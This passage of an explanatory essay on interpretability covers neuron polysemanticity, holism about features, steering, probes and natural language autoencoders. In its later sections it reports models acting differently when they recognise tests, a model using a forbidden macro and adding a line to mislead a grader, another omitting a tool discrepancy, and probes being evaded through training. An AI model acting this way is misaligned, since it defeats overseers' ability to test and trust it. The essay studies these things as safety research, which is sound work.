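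Some of the most enthusiastic reactions came from OpenAI employees. OpenAI had been in talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*. Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the result. When it raised $50 million in 2025, it was developing an interpretability platform, Ember, with customers, according to SVDaily's *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (2025). These interests make independent checks more valuable, though they don't make the findings wrong.

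The essay's examples show how much the count depends on the definition. One neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Another responds strongly to Donald Trump and weakly to MAGA hats and people connected with him. An auditor who looks only at strong activations would find one job for each neuron, but might find two or three after including weak ones. Cammarata acknowledges that the exact percentage depends on where the auditor sets the threshold.

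A label can also be too broad to be useful. *NeuronScope* (2026), which presents a system for explaining polysemantic neurons, criticizes existing methods for forcing a single description on each neuron, which produces vague generalizations. An invented example in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, meant to explain Cammarata's idea, also illustrates the risk. A neuron responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and warships, which seem unrelated until someone notices that they all come from Italy. But Italy produces so many things that "made in Italy" would fit plenty of random lists. If the label is right, the neuron should respond more strongly to Italian shotguns than to American ones.

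The broader a label is, the more likely it is to fit a set of examples by chance. A label that applies to half of all passages has about a one in a million chance (0.5²⁰) of fitting 20 unrelated passages. An AI agent that can combine conditions freely has far more than a million labels this broad to choose from, so it could probably find one that fits. A label that applies to only 1 passage in 1,000 has a 1 in 10⁶⁰ chance of fitting all 20, and no search would find one that fits by luck. A narrow label that fits is therefore much better evidence of a single job than a broad one, provided the examples are unrelated, unlike twenty photographs of cats and cars, which count as only two kinds of example.

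A good control for the audits would be to create artificial neurons with two jobs. Researchers could mix the strongest examples of two unrelated neurons, present them as the examples of one neuron, and count how often the auditors still report a single job. Suppose the auditors recognise every genuine single-job neuron but also report one job for 60% of the mixtures. If the true share of single-job neurons is s, the audit will report

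s + 0.6(1 − s)

If the reported share were 90%, the true share would then be 75%. If only 10% of the mixtures misled the auditors, the true share would be about 89%.

Observers can also make the opposite mistake and overlook a real common property. A comment on the Alignment Forum essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes a hypothetical researcher who knows little thermodynamics and is studying a direction that tracks entropy. The researcher sees it respond both to warmer systems and to two gases mixing, and concludes that it must be polysemantic.

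Some of Cammarata's examples support this reply without broadening the label. One neuron in a frontier language model responded mostly to "pr", but also to some web addresses in base64 and some Bengali text. He first took it for an arbitrary mixture, but the decoded addresses contained "pr" words, and the translated Bengali fit the pattern too. The Titanic neuron also seemed to have unrelated jobs, but in many of these cases it was detecting that the word "boat" was about to come next. The auditing tool had missed this because it used only the preceding text. In the small samples he has studied most closely, Cammarata estimates that about 97% of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures, judging by their strong activations.

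He also thinks that the number of meanings matters less than why they share a neuron. Hyperdimensional quotes him as saying that monosemanticity, or having a single meaning, is "almost the wrong question", and that it is better to ask what a neuron lets through and what it keeps out. He would treat a neuron's two or three meanings as a group. This answers part of Nanda's objection but weakens the claim, because a neuron's meanings can be related for good reasons and still need a label with several parts.

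Cammarata has acknowledged that some readers took his claims too far. According to Newsroom America, he says the good news is not a full solution, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

### Testing neurons by what they do

Goodfire published the promised technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), on 10 November. The paper studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which divides many of its neurons into groups called experts and uses only some of the experts for each token.

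Tigges and colleagues have a clearer criterion for a neuron's job than the essay does. They trace which earlier parts of the network activate a neuron and how later parts use its output, then group similar cases into "modes". Two very different texts can belong to the same mode if the neuron plays the same role in both. Most neurons had only one mode, or one with a far larger causal effect than any other. The paper also reports that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, and it describes a Colorado neuron with a rare tornado mode. It concludes that a neuron's important activations have a small set of functions, which is a more modest claim than saying that every neuron has one.

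They also tested written descriptions of the neurons. A judge given a description could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Like the detection tests for SAE features, this test is fairly easy to pass. In a harder test, they used the descriptions to write texts that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This would be difficult with a vague description, but a description that left out a rare second mode could still pass.

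Another test measured how well the descriptions predict a neuron's effect on the model. Ablating a neuron makes the model's predictions worse, and putting back activations simulated from the description can undo some of that loss. For strong activations, the simulations recovered 73% of the maximum that could be recovered.

One experiment supports the focus on strong activations. For each token, Tigges and colleagues kept only the strongest 7.8% of the neuron activations in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero. The model's prediction loss rose by 2.9%. So the weak activations, which are hardest to describe, contribute little to average performance, though they could still matter on unusual inputs.

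The LessWrong post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), by inneratom-ai, extends this test to 23 open models. It measures what share of its neurons each model has to keep for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has about 35 times as many neurons as the smallest, so it needed about 20 times as many per token. Larger models therefore use their neurons more selectively, but following their computation requires tracking more active neurons.

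The choice of text could also affect all of these results. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), testingthewaters argues that interpretability matters most in unfamiliar situations, and suggests testing the neurons on gibberish, malicious prompts, and invented patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. A neuron that has one job in ordinary text might have a different job in these kinds of text.

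Researchers outside Goodfire have also found neurons useful units to study. Arora and colleagues had already shown that circuits made of neurons can be as sparse as those made of SAE features. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what neurons add to a model's output and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron could still contribute one concept in some contexts and an unrelated one in others. Shone and Dunlap work at Anthropic, which invested in Goodfire in 2025, so their study is not completely independent of Goodfire.

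One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the name "John" both when the text is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatically written description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention John. Its inputs suggest two unrelated jobs, but it has only one when judged by its output.

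## Does understanding one feature require understanding the rest of the network?

The "John" neuron seems to have two functions until we look at what it promotes. Its role might look different again if we knew which later neurons respond to it and which others have to be active at the same time. Each new relation can change the explanation, so we need a way to decide how much of the network an explanation of one neuron or feature has to cover.

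### The combination argument

The case for including the rest of the network starts from a short argument:

1. A feature's role includes what it does in combination with other features.
2. Studying the feature alone leaves these combinations out.
3. Studying the feature alone therefore leaves out part of its role.

The simplest example is a unit that reads two inputs, a and b, each of which is either 0 or 1:

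output = ReLU(a + b − 1.5)

If only one of a and b is on, the sum is −0.5 and the output is 0. If both are on, the output is 0.5. A researcher who switches a on and off while b is off will therefore see no change in this unit's output.

Testing more examples helps only if a and b are both active in some of them. Suppose b is active on 1 input in 1,000, independently of a. Someone who ablates a on 1,000 inputs where it is active has a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of never seeing b active.

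Neel Nanda raised a version of this problem in response to Cammarata's essay. According to Hindustan Times, he worries that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does but will find it hard to guarantee that they understand all of it. In his example, a neuron for pointed objects and a neuron for socks are harmless separately but might contribute to a plan for world domination when both are active. In the formula, a would be pointed objects, b would be socks, and the unit would set off the plan. The label "pointed objects" would be accurate, and the neuron would look harmless in every experiment without socks.

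One could reply that a part's role doesn't include everything it contributes to. Most ransom notes contain the letter "e", but we can understand the letter without reading any of them. In Nanda's example, the pointed-objects neuron adds the same fixed direction to the residual stream whenever something pointed is present. The danger comes from the unit that combines the neuron's output with a signal for socks, so we should study that unit.

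This reply is less convincing for neurons that control other parts of the network. In a passage quoted by Hyperdimensional, Cammarata himself says he now thinks of neurons as "control flow", and that a neuron's job is often to gate a region of the network. The effect of a gate depends on what the gated region does. We could know exactly what a neuron adds to the residual stream and still not know whether it leads to a joke or a refusal.

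So the argument shows that studying a feature alone can miss part of its role, but it doesn't yet show that we have to understand the rest of the network. That would follow only if the relations that matter extended to most of the network and understanding a feature meant knowing its whole role. In the example, we need to know about b and the unit that reads it, but not how the network computes b or what else b affects.

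We also don't need to learn the combinations one by one. A unit that reads 100 on-off inputs can receive 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰, but 100 weights and one constant determine its response to all of them. This works for a single step, but the effects of a feature over many layers don't usually reduce to such a short list of numbers.

### Holism, atomism and molecularism

Philosophers have long debated a similar question about meaning. In an encyclopedia article on holism (1998), Ned Block distinguishes three positions. Holists hold that a sentence's meaning depends on its place in a whole web of sentences or beliefs. Atomists hold that it depends on none of the web. Molecularists hold that it depends on a small part, which people with otherwise different webs can share. For a molecularist, the meaning of "bachelor" might include its link to "unmarried" but not the belief that a particular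 uncle is a bachelor.

People can take the same positions on features. An atomist would say that a feature represents Arabic script because of how it relates to Arabic script, whatever other features the network has. A molecularist would say that what it represents also depends on the features that directly compute it and use it, and a holist would say that it depends on everything else in the network too.

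Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore attacked holism about meaning in *Holism: A Shopper's Guide* (1992). If every relation counts toward a word's meaning, two people who disagree about anything no longer mean quite the same thing by any of their words. If every relation in a network likewise counted toward a feature's identity, one more step of training would turn every feature into a different one, because it slightly changes a large share of the weights. The Arabic-script features that Bricken and colleagues found in two separately trained models could not be the same feature, and no finding about a feature could be confirmed in a second network.

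Holists can reply that two meanings may be similar without being identical. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (Grindrod, 2026) explains that Fodor and Lepore thought holists had no respectable notion of similarity. Language models seem to provide one, because they represent words as points in a space and we can measure the distance between them. But two words can be close in one space and far apart in another, and Fodor and Lepore asked what determines the right space.

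In earlier work, Grindrod and two colleagues answered that we should compare a word's neighbours instead of its position. Two spaces represent a word's meaning in the same way to the extent that they give it the same nearest neighbours. For example, the five words closest to "cat" might be "dog", "kitten", "pet", "mouse" and "lion" in one space, and "dog", "kitten", "pet", "tiger" and "fur" in another. The two spaces share three of the five neighbours, and we can make this comparison even if they have different numbers of dimensions.

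This makes graded similarity precise only if we can recognise the same neighbour in both spaces. We can mostly do this for words by their spelling, but features have no spelling, so researchers who compare two models usually match features by their activations on the same text. They therefore identify each feature by what activates it before considering its relations to other features, which is closer to atomism than a strict holist should accept.

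### Are features the parts of meanings?

Grindrod mainly asks whether SAE features undermine holism about language models. Grindrod describes the view of meaning that seems to be built into these models, without claiming that it is correct. Word2vec, an early network with a single hidden layer of typically about 300 neurons, places words close together if they occur in similar contexts. A word's position reflects its meaning only in relation to the positions of other words, and Grindrod thinks the same is true of transformers.

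SAEs suggest an alternative, which Grindrod calls the feature composition view. The meaning of "king" might consist of features such as "masculine", "royal" and "leader", each present to some degree. In "Edith got a toy lion for her birthday", the model might remove "ferocious" and "dangerous" from "lion" and add "cuddly". On this view, a word gets its meaning from its features, and its distance from other words is only a result of them.

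An SAE rebuilds each activation by adding features together, but Grindrod argues by analogy that this doesn't make the features parts of a meaning. If we printed every English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten columns, some columns would be identical, so we could use the same strip to put together many different words. The strip would reflect the font and the layout, and the words that shared it would not have to share any part of their meaning. The analogy is limited because a strip of paper does nothing, while steering with a feature can change what a model writes. Grindrod accepts that successful steering suggests the feature has a causal role, but a feature can have effects without being part of a meaning.

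To see what the parts look like in practice, Grindrod examined the word "growing" in a sentence from *Moby-Dick*, in which the narrator finds himself growing grim about the mouth. In the one-layer model studied by Bricken and colleagues, four features were noticeably active on this word:

| What activates the feature | Activation, as a share of the feature's maximum |
|---|---|
| Forms of "grow" | 45% |
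| Words that predict "me", "myself" or "I" | 15% |
| Words ending in "-ing" | 12% |
| Physical verbs related to the human body | 8% |

The features for "grow" and "-ing" identify the form of the word. According to its machine-written label, the "me" feature also responds to words about the passage of time, which fits a narrator describing his own change of mood. The last feature's machine-written label, physical actions involving force, doesn't fit "growing" at all. But the feature's strongest examples included "his knees flexed" and "eyes fluttered shut", so Grindrod suggests that it responds to verbs that go with parts of the body, in this sentence the mouth.

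The four features describe the role of "growing" in the sentence quite well, but they don't build its meaning out of simpler meanings. Most of the core meaning comes from the "grow" feature alone. Grindrod compares this to an objection Fodor made to definitions. If "red" means "coloured" plus some other property, that property has to distinguish red from all other colours. It is hard to see how anything could have that property without being coloured, so "coloured" adds nothing. Similarly, once a word has the "grow" feature, other features can add little to its meaning.

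Grindrod chose "growing" because so few features were active on it, which should favour the composition view, but it is only one word in a very small model. For broader evidence, Grindrod lists 25 randomly chosen features from five layers of Gemma-2-2B. They include features for salt, roofs, air conditioning systems and the "namespace" keyword in computer code, all of which seem too specific to be the building blocks of other meanings. Larger SAEs are harder still to reconcile with the composition view, because some have tens of millions of features, far more than there are words for them to build.

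A sample of 25 features from Matryoshka SAEs looked only slightly better. These SAEs sort their features into nested groups, and training pushes some groups to be more general. But one feature in the most general group was about error handling in a particular way of running code, while the feature for the word "the" was in the most specific group. The labels are automatic and nobody tested them for this purpose, so the samples can't rule out basic meanings, but they do show that the evidence for basic meanings is weak.

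Grindrod thinks the way researchers use SAEs fits atomism better than it fits composition. An SAE produces a flat list of features, and each gets a label without reference to the others. Grindrod would rather treat features like words and place them in the same network of similar meanings. In Anthropic's map of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, the Helen Keller feature is close to the Jane Goodall feature.

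Infinitely many directions lie between any two features, which is a difficulty because a network needs separate nodes. Grindrod replies that most of these directions probably mean nothing, since we wouldn't expect a meaningful feature halfway between salt and air conditioning. The reply rests on intuition, and Grindrod allows for exceptions, such as the shifting threshold for "tall".

Even if Grindrod is right, this kind of holism doesn't support the combination argument, because the holism concerns similarity in meaning and the combination argument concerns cause and effect. The Helen Keller and Jane Goodall features could be close neighbours and never affect each other. In the earlier example with bridges and card games, one feature suppressed the other although they had little in common. Someone could know every feature's neighbours in meaning and still not know how the network computes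 or uses any of them.

### Parts, wholes and tacit rules

Causal relations can even affect how many features there are. *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) splits a polysemantic neuron into several "virtual" neurons by finding the circuit relevant to each of its meanings. Applied to the cat-and-car neuron, such a method might show that fur and ear detectors activate it on cats and headlight detectors activate it on cars, which would count in favour of two features. If the same slanted-edge detectors activate it in both cases, Cammarata's V shape looks more likely.

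Different circuits can compute the same feature. A model may recognise the Golden Gate Bridge from a photograph through one circuit and from its name through another, and most people would still call the result one feature. The circuits are evidence about what a unit is, but we also have to decide which differences between circuits matter.

In *The "strong" feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), interpretability researcher Lewis Smith questions whether a list of features could ever be complete. It is fairly well established that networks represent some properties as directions. The strong hypothesis adds that such features account for nearly everything a network does, so a full list of them would explain the network. Finding many good features supports the weaker claim but not the stronger one. Grindrod also cites Smith's point that standard methods ignore possible relations between SAE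 features, such as one being a composite of others.

Part of Smith's worry is that a network may follow tacit rules, meaning rules it doesn't explicitly represent. In a well-known example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, a programmer complained that a rival's chess program thought it should get its queen out early. The program did tend to do this, but no part of it represented that rule. The tendency resulted from how the parts worked together, so a list of accurate labels for the parts would not mention it.

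Lena Kästner and Barnaby Crook make a related argument in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (2024) against the divide-and-conquer strategy of explaining an AI system piece by piece, which they say doesn't show how the system works as a whole. They want researchers to coordinate several methods to find the system's functional organisation, as biologists do for organisms. The modular addition neurons illustrate their point, because each neuron contributes one thin rectangle to an area.

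But this shows that understanding the parts isn't enough to understand the whole. We may still be able to understand a part without understanding the whole, and how much of the whole we need seems to depend on the part. To understand a spark plug, we have to know that it ignites fuel in a cylinder, but we can ignore the gearbox. To understand one of the addition neurons, we have to know about the other rectangles, because a single rectangle has no purpose without them.

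Another, more direct reason to require some relations is that many philosophers describe understanding as a grasp of connections, as Beckmann and Queloz point out. Wittgenstein wrote of "seeing connections", and Jonathan Kvanvig describes understanding as grasping how pieces of information explain and relate to one another. Beckmann and Queloz use this idea to ask what language models understand, but it applies to researchers too. If it is right, someone who knows only that a feature is active on bridges doesn't yet understand the feature, though the idea doesn't specify how many connections they would need to grasp.

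### Degrees of understanding and relevant detail

In *Understanding phenomena* (2015), Christoph Kelp treats understanding as a matter of degree. Someone understands a subject maximally if their knowledge of it is fully comprehensive and as well connected as possible, and other people understand it better the closer they come to this. A person counts as understanding the subject, without qualification, when they come close enough to succeed at the tasks that matter in the context, given the necessary skills and suitable conditions.

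On this account, understanding comes in degrees, and the combination argument describes the upper end of the scale. A researcher who knows what activates a feature and what it promotes partly understands it, and learns more by discovering what suppresses it. Nanda's missing combination would still be a gap, but how serious it is depends on the task. For example, someone who wants to know why a model mentioned scissors can probably ignore socks.

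The alternative, that understanding any feature requires understanding all of them, is very demanding, because one feature that nobody could find would prevent us from understanding any. Hyperdimensional quotes Chris Olah as saying that a large part of what networks contain may be "effectively unobservable dark matter". Yet researchers who know about the curve detectors clearly know something that others don't. A holist could answer that this knowledge is only partial, but then the disagreement is mostly about how much knowledge to call "understanding".

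Carl Craver and David Kaplan ask a similar question about explanations in *Are More Details Better?* (2020). They call an explanation complete when it includes all the details relevant to what we want to explain and no others. Relevance depends on a contrast, because we always explain why one thing happened instead of another. They reject the view that every added detail improves a mechanistic explanation, which some critics had attributed to philosophers who favour such explanations.

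Which features best explain an answer depends on the alternative we compare it with. When Claude 3.5 Haiku calculates 36 + 59, the features for the last digits are the most relevant to why it answers 95 instead of 94, while the features that estimate the size of the sum matter more to why it answers 95 instead of 85. Neither explanation requires understanding unrelated features, such as those for bridges or Arabic script.

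This fits findings about individual behaviours. Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 neurons to account for subject-verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B, and many connections in other models turned out to be interference. A complete description that doesn't pick out what matters wouldn't be much use anyway. Anyone who downloads an open model already has a complete description of it in its billions of weights, and nobody considers that an explanation.

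### Can researchers judge relevance in advance?

Selecting the relevant details seems to require knowing them first. If we have to know all of a feature's relations before we can discard the irrelevant ones, the appeal to relevance doesn't save any work. We can test this by adding a weak input, c, to the unit from the beginning of this section:

output = ReLU(a + b + 0.01c − 1.5)

If c is also either 0 or 1, it can never switch the unit on. If a is active and b is not, the largest possible sum is 1 + 0.01 − 1.5 = −0.49. If both a and b are active, c changes the output from 0.5 to 0.51 at most. So once we know the size of c's weight, we can ignore c for most purposes, even if we have no idea what activates it.

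Many weak inputs can matter together. With 60 inputs like c, all active at once, the unit switches on when a is active and b is not, because 1 + 0.6 − 1.5 = 0.1. If we dismissed the 60 inputs one at a time, we would get the unit's behaviour wrong. With only 40 such inputs, the sum in the same case could never exceed −0.1, so we could safely ignore them all. We can tell these situations apart using a complete list of the weights, which a computer can produce without anyone labelling any features.

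Later layers make this harder because they might multiply the unit's output by 100, which would turn c's contribution of 0.01 into 1. To prove that a connection never matters, we would have to bound its possible effects all the way to the output, and these bounds usually become too loose to be useful long before that.

Averages over ordinary text are easier to calculate, but they are worst at finding the combinations that Nanda worries about. If b is on for 1 input in 1,000, a's average effect through the original unit when a is active is 0.5/1,000, or 0.0005. A filter that discards average effects below 0.01 would remove this connection, even though a and b together always switch the unit on.

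Researchers can search for such combinations without testing every pair. Suppose a unit they are monitoring switches on only when feature a and one particular feature out of 1,000 others are both active. They can hold feature a active, activate 500 of the others at once, and check whether the unit responds. If it does, the missing feature is among those 500; if not, it is among the rest. By halving the group each time, they find it in about ten tests instead of up to 1,000. This assumes that one partner is enough and that activating hundreds of features doesn't disturb the network in other ways. If feature a needs two partners, the first split might separate them, and neither half would produce a response.

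How easily we can label a part of a network is also a poor guide to its relevance. The Register's *DeepMind boffins brain-damage AI to find out what makes it tick* (2018) describes a study in which DeepMind researchers deleted neurons from image classifiers, individually and in groups. Deleting neurons with an obvious interpretation, such as "cat neurons", changed performance very little, and the researchers concluded that they should try to explain all neurons instead of only the easy ones. The cat neurons could still have been useful, since other neurons may have compensated for their loss. But someone who had studied only the cat neurons would have had a poor idea of what the network relied on.

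So we can sometimes judge relevance before we understand the relations, but we need some information about them. This is easiest when we have a particular output to explain, because we can trace backwards from it. Showing that a feature will never contribute to some behaviour is much harder, because we have to rule out combinations that may not have occurred yet.

### Do explanations constrain one another?

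Cammarata thinks that studying the whole network could make its individual parts easier to understand. In passages quoted by thezvi, he compares interpretability to a jigsaw puzzle or a crossword, since each explanation has to fit those around it and so limits what the rest can be. He adds that larger models have narrower neurons, which are easier to recognise. He therefore suggests that understanding the whole network may be easier than understanding only the parts we care about most.

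He applies this to the search for deception. He says "deception" is a useful idea to start with, but the neurons behind deceptive behaviour probably have a fine structure that is hard to guess without looking. On Zvi Mowshowitz's reading, it would be easier to understand the whole network first and then examine the area of interest than to find a vague concept among many unexplained neurons.

The effect Cammarata describes occurs in at least some cases. The feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 looked like a feature for sums ending in 5 until researchers saw its connections. Such constraints could add up quickly. Suppose a neuron has ten plausible labels, only one of which is right, and each neighbour we understand rules out half of the remaining wrong ones. After four neighbours, an average of about 0.6 wrong labels would be left.

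This assumes that the neighbours' labels are right. If each has a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others, there is only about a 66% chance that all four are. One wrong label could rule out the correct answer, and the mistake would then affect the next neuron. A set of labels can also fit together well and still be wrong, because a neural network, unlike a crossword, isn't designed to have only one solution. The clock explanation, for example, fit much of the output of a network that used the pizza method.

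Whether a whole network is easier to understand than a single neuron also depends on what "easier" means. Suppose a network has a million neurons, and each takes 100 hours to understand in isolation but one hour once its surroundings are known. Understanding all of them would take at least a million hours, which is enough time to study 10,000 in isolation. For someone interested in a single neuron, understanding the whole network would be easier only if the neuron could not be understood at all without it. AI agents that do most of the work would reduce the effort, but they would also reduce it for the single neuron. Cammarata presents the idea cautiously. He also suggests that studying a network's own mechanisms might be most of what interpretability needs, but he describes this as highly speculative.

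The crossword comparison may even support a smaller project than understanding the whole network. The letters of one answer depend directly on the words that cross it, and we can often fill it in while the far corner is still blank. If networks are similar, most of the help in understanding a feature would come from understanding its immediate neighbours, as a molecularist would expect.

Researchers could test Cammarata's claim on neurons whose functions they already know, such as the curve detectors. They could hide the neuron's own activating examples from an AI agent, give it the connections and labels of the direct neighbours, and ask it to predict the neuron's responses. A second agent would do the same task with the connections and labels for the whole network. If the second agent did much better, that would be good evidence for the claim. Researchers could also add a few false labels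 to see how far the errors spread.

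## How much understanding do practical uses of features need?

Researchers already use features, and other directions in activation space, in networks that nobody fully understands. How much they need to know depends on what they want to do. Changing a model's behaviour takes the least understanding. Detecting a known property takes more, explaining an unexpected behaviour takes still more, and showing that a model lacks a dangerous tendency takes the most.

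### Changing behaviour

Someone who steers a model needs to know how changing the feature affects the output, including side effects, on the kinds of prompt where they will use it. They don't need to know what normally activates the feature or how the network computes it. The network doesn't even have to use the direction in its normal operation. The mixed direction in the sentiment calculation, which changed the output through a normally unused route, would be good enough for steering.

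Simpler methods can therefore compete with SAEs. One common method, difference in means, needs only two sets of text. If a model's average activation is (3, 1) on French text and (1, 1) on English text, the difference is (2, 0), and adding this difference to the model's activations pushes it towards French. Lamsiyah and colleagues report results from CLaS-Bench, which tests whether steering can make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct give relevant answers in a chosen language. Difference in means scored 84.5 with the model's own activations and 42.3 with SAE features. The two settings used different layers, so the SAE may not explain the whole gap.

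*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) describes a case where steering made safety tests useful again. Anthropic's existing alignment tests had found a misalignment rate of 0% in Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. When Anthropic researchers subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness (the model's representation of being in a test), the rate rose to about 8%. SAE features did no better than this simple steering vector.

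The researchers could do this without knowing how the model recognises a test, but they needed to know that the direction affected evaluation awareness and not something else. If subtracting a random direction of the same size had raised the rate to 6%, for example, most of the increase would probably have come from damage to the model.

### Detecting a known property

To use a feature as a detector, we need to be right about which inputs activate it. The feature needs high sensitivity and specificity on the text it will monitor, but its effects and connections can stay unknown.

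The usual alternative to SAE features is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled examples to read one direction in the model's activations. The DeepMind team expected probes built from SAE features to work better on unfamiliar text, because people could interpret them. They mostly did not, and SAEs also worked poorly for unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a model. After spending much of 2024 on SAEs, the team decided to give them lower priority.

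Other comparisons have been more favourable to SAEs, but their results depend on the baseline. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a study by Gallifant and colleagues (2025) in which SAE classifiers did well against classifiers that used only the activation on the last token. If a text describes a crime in its first sentence and ends with "thank you", the last token may carry little information about the crime. When Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) tested stronger ordinary classifiers that combined information from all the tokens, the apparent advantage of SAEs shrank.

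A probe's advantage is that researchers can fit its direction to the property they care about, while an SAE's directions are fixed before they choose that property. For instance, the "starts with S" feature was inactive on "short", although a simple classifier could identify the first letter from the same activation.

Probes have weaknesses too. The blog Astral Codex Ten points out that a probe for cats is limited by the contexts used to build it, and might miss cats in biology or in metaphors. If developers train the model with a penalty whenever the probe responds, training may move the concept to a direction the probe doesn't detect.

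How accurate a detector has to be depends on how rare the property is. Suppose 1 conversation in 10,000 contains a plan to deceive the user. A detector that catches 90% of these conversations but also flags 1% of harmless ones would produce about 100 false alarms for every real one. That may be acceptable if a second check that uses more resources follows, but a single alarm would be very weak evidence of deception.

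Developers use probes in audits. According to Astral Codex Ten, Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports the model's safety tests, describes a probe for evaluation awareness. The probe responded between 8% and 17% of the time during the tests. Its responses give researchers a reason to distrust some of the results, but they don't explain how the model recognised the tests.

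### Suggesting hypotheses about unexpected behaviour

Researchers can use a probe only after they have chosen a property to look for. When a model does something strange, they may not know what to look for, and a ready-made list of features can help. Lamsiyah and colleagues, citing Peng and colleagues (2025), write that an SAE's features can help with this kind of exploration even if they are not the best tool for a predefined task.

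The DeepMind team reached a similar conclusion. They credit SAEs with revealing that models represent whether they can recall facts about a person or thing, and with revealing hidden goals and planning. They recommend building a dataset instead of using SAEs when researchers can already specify the property they are looking for.

None of the four claims about a feature has to be true at the start of such an investigation, because a wrong label only wastes the time it takes to check. If one label in five gives a good lead and each check takes an hour, finding a good lead takes five hours on average. But before researchers accept an explanation, they need to know what activates the relevant features, what those features change, and enough of the connections to show that the behaviour depends on them. They don't need to know what the features do in unrelated behaviour.

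### Turning activations into text

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced another source of hypotheses. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes a whole activation in a few short paragraphs, so nobody has to label individual features. It consists of two modified copies of the language model under study:

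1. The verbalizer receives an activation in the place where it would normally receive a word, and writes a description.
2. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to reproduce the activation.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* describes this as a round trip from activation to text and back. The researchers score it by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − m‖²)

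Here x is the original activation, x̂ is the reconstruction, and m is the average activation. Always guessing the average gives an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. If guessing the average gives a squared error of 10 and the NLA's squared error is 3, the NLA's FVE is 0.7.

At first, the verbalizer wrote nonsense. The researchers therefore had another model, Claude Opus 4.5, read passages of text and summarise what a language model might be "thinking about" at the end of each one. Training both copies on these summaries gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then made the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions that led to accurate reconstructions, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier style. The finished NLAs reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

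Anthropic used NLAs in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in other languages. In one case, the model answered in Russian, and the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" didn't stop the model from answering in Russian. The researchers suspected that someone had translated the prompts in some training examples into English but left the responses in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

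In another case, a user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool that researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The NLA's descriptions indicated that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool. An attribution graph supported this and connected the earlier computation to the reported answer, which the descriptions alone would not have done. Features for "ends with 91" were active on the original problem and outweighed an "ends in 92" feature on the tool's result.

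The evidence is weaker for an example from the audit of Mythos Preview. The task prohibited macros, but the model used one and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its script. The NLA's descriptions called this a way to mislead the grader, though the model had not written that it meant to do so.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied similar behaviour in Opus 4.6. When they asked for an odd number but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, the model nearly always gave an even number. They then changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the NLA's descriptions, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, and steered the model with the difference. The model gave odd numbers more often than when they steered it with a random direction. This shows that edited descriptions can have the expected effect, though in a different model and task. The original behaviour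 was also fragile, and they could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

### How far can researchers trust the descriptions?

An NLA's descriptions often contain invented details. *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that 64% of the Opus 4.6 NLA's claims about a text's theme were right, compared with 28% of its claims about people or things and 24% of its claims about details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes that recur over several tokens instead of trusting individual claims.

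The same essay tests whether training can make up for bad initial summaries. One NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, started from ordinary summaries by Claude, and another from summaries Claude had deliberately made false. After training, their FVEs were almost the same, at 0.70 and 0.68, but 99.3% of the second NLA's claims were still implausible. Even the first NLA's share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning.

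One likely reason is that the false summaries usually still quoted the last word of the text correctly. An NLA trained only on the last paragraph of each summary, which describes this word, reached an FVE of 0.67. A description can therefore score well when only a small part of it is accurate. The Opus 4.6 NLA was much more accurate than these small NLAs despite a lower FVE of 0.61, so a higher FVE doesn't mean more accurate descriptions. The small NLAs' failure rates also may not carry over to larger models.

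Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that this problem comes from the training objective itself. The score measures how well a description identifies an activation, not whether it correctly explains what the activation does. For example, a description might state that an activation occurs on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the first part is enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation, then deleting the second part, or replacing it with a false claim that the model is guessing the reader's social class, need not lower the score.

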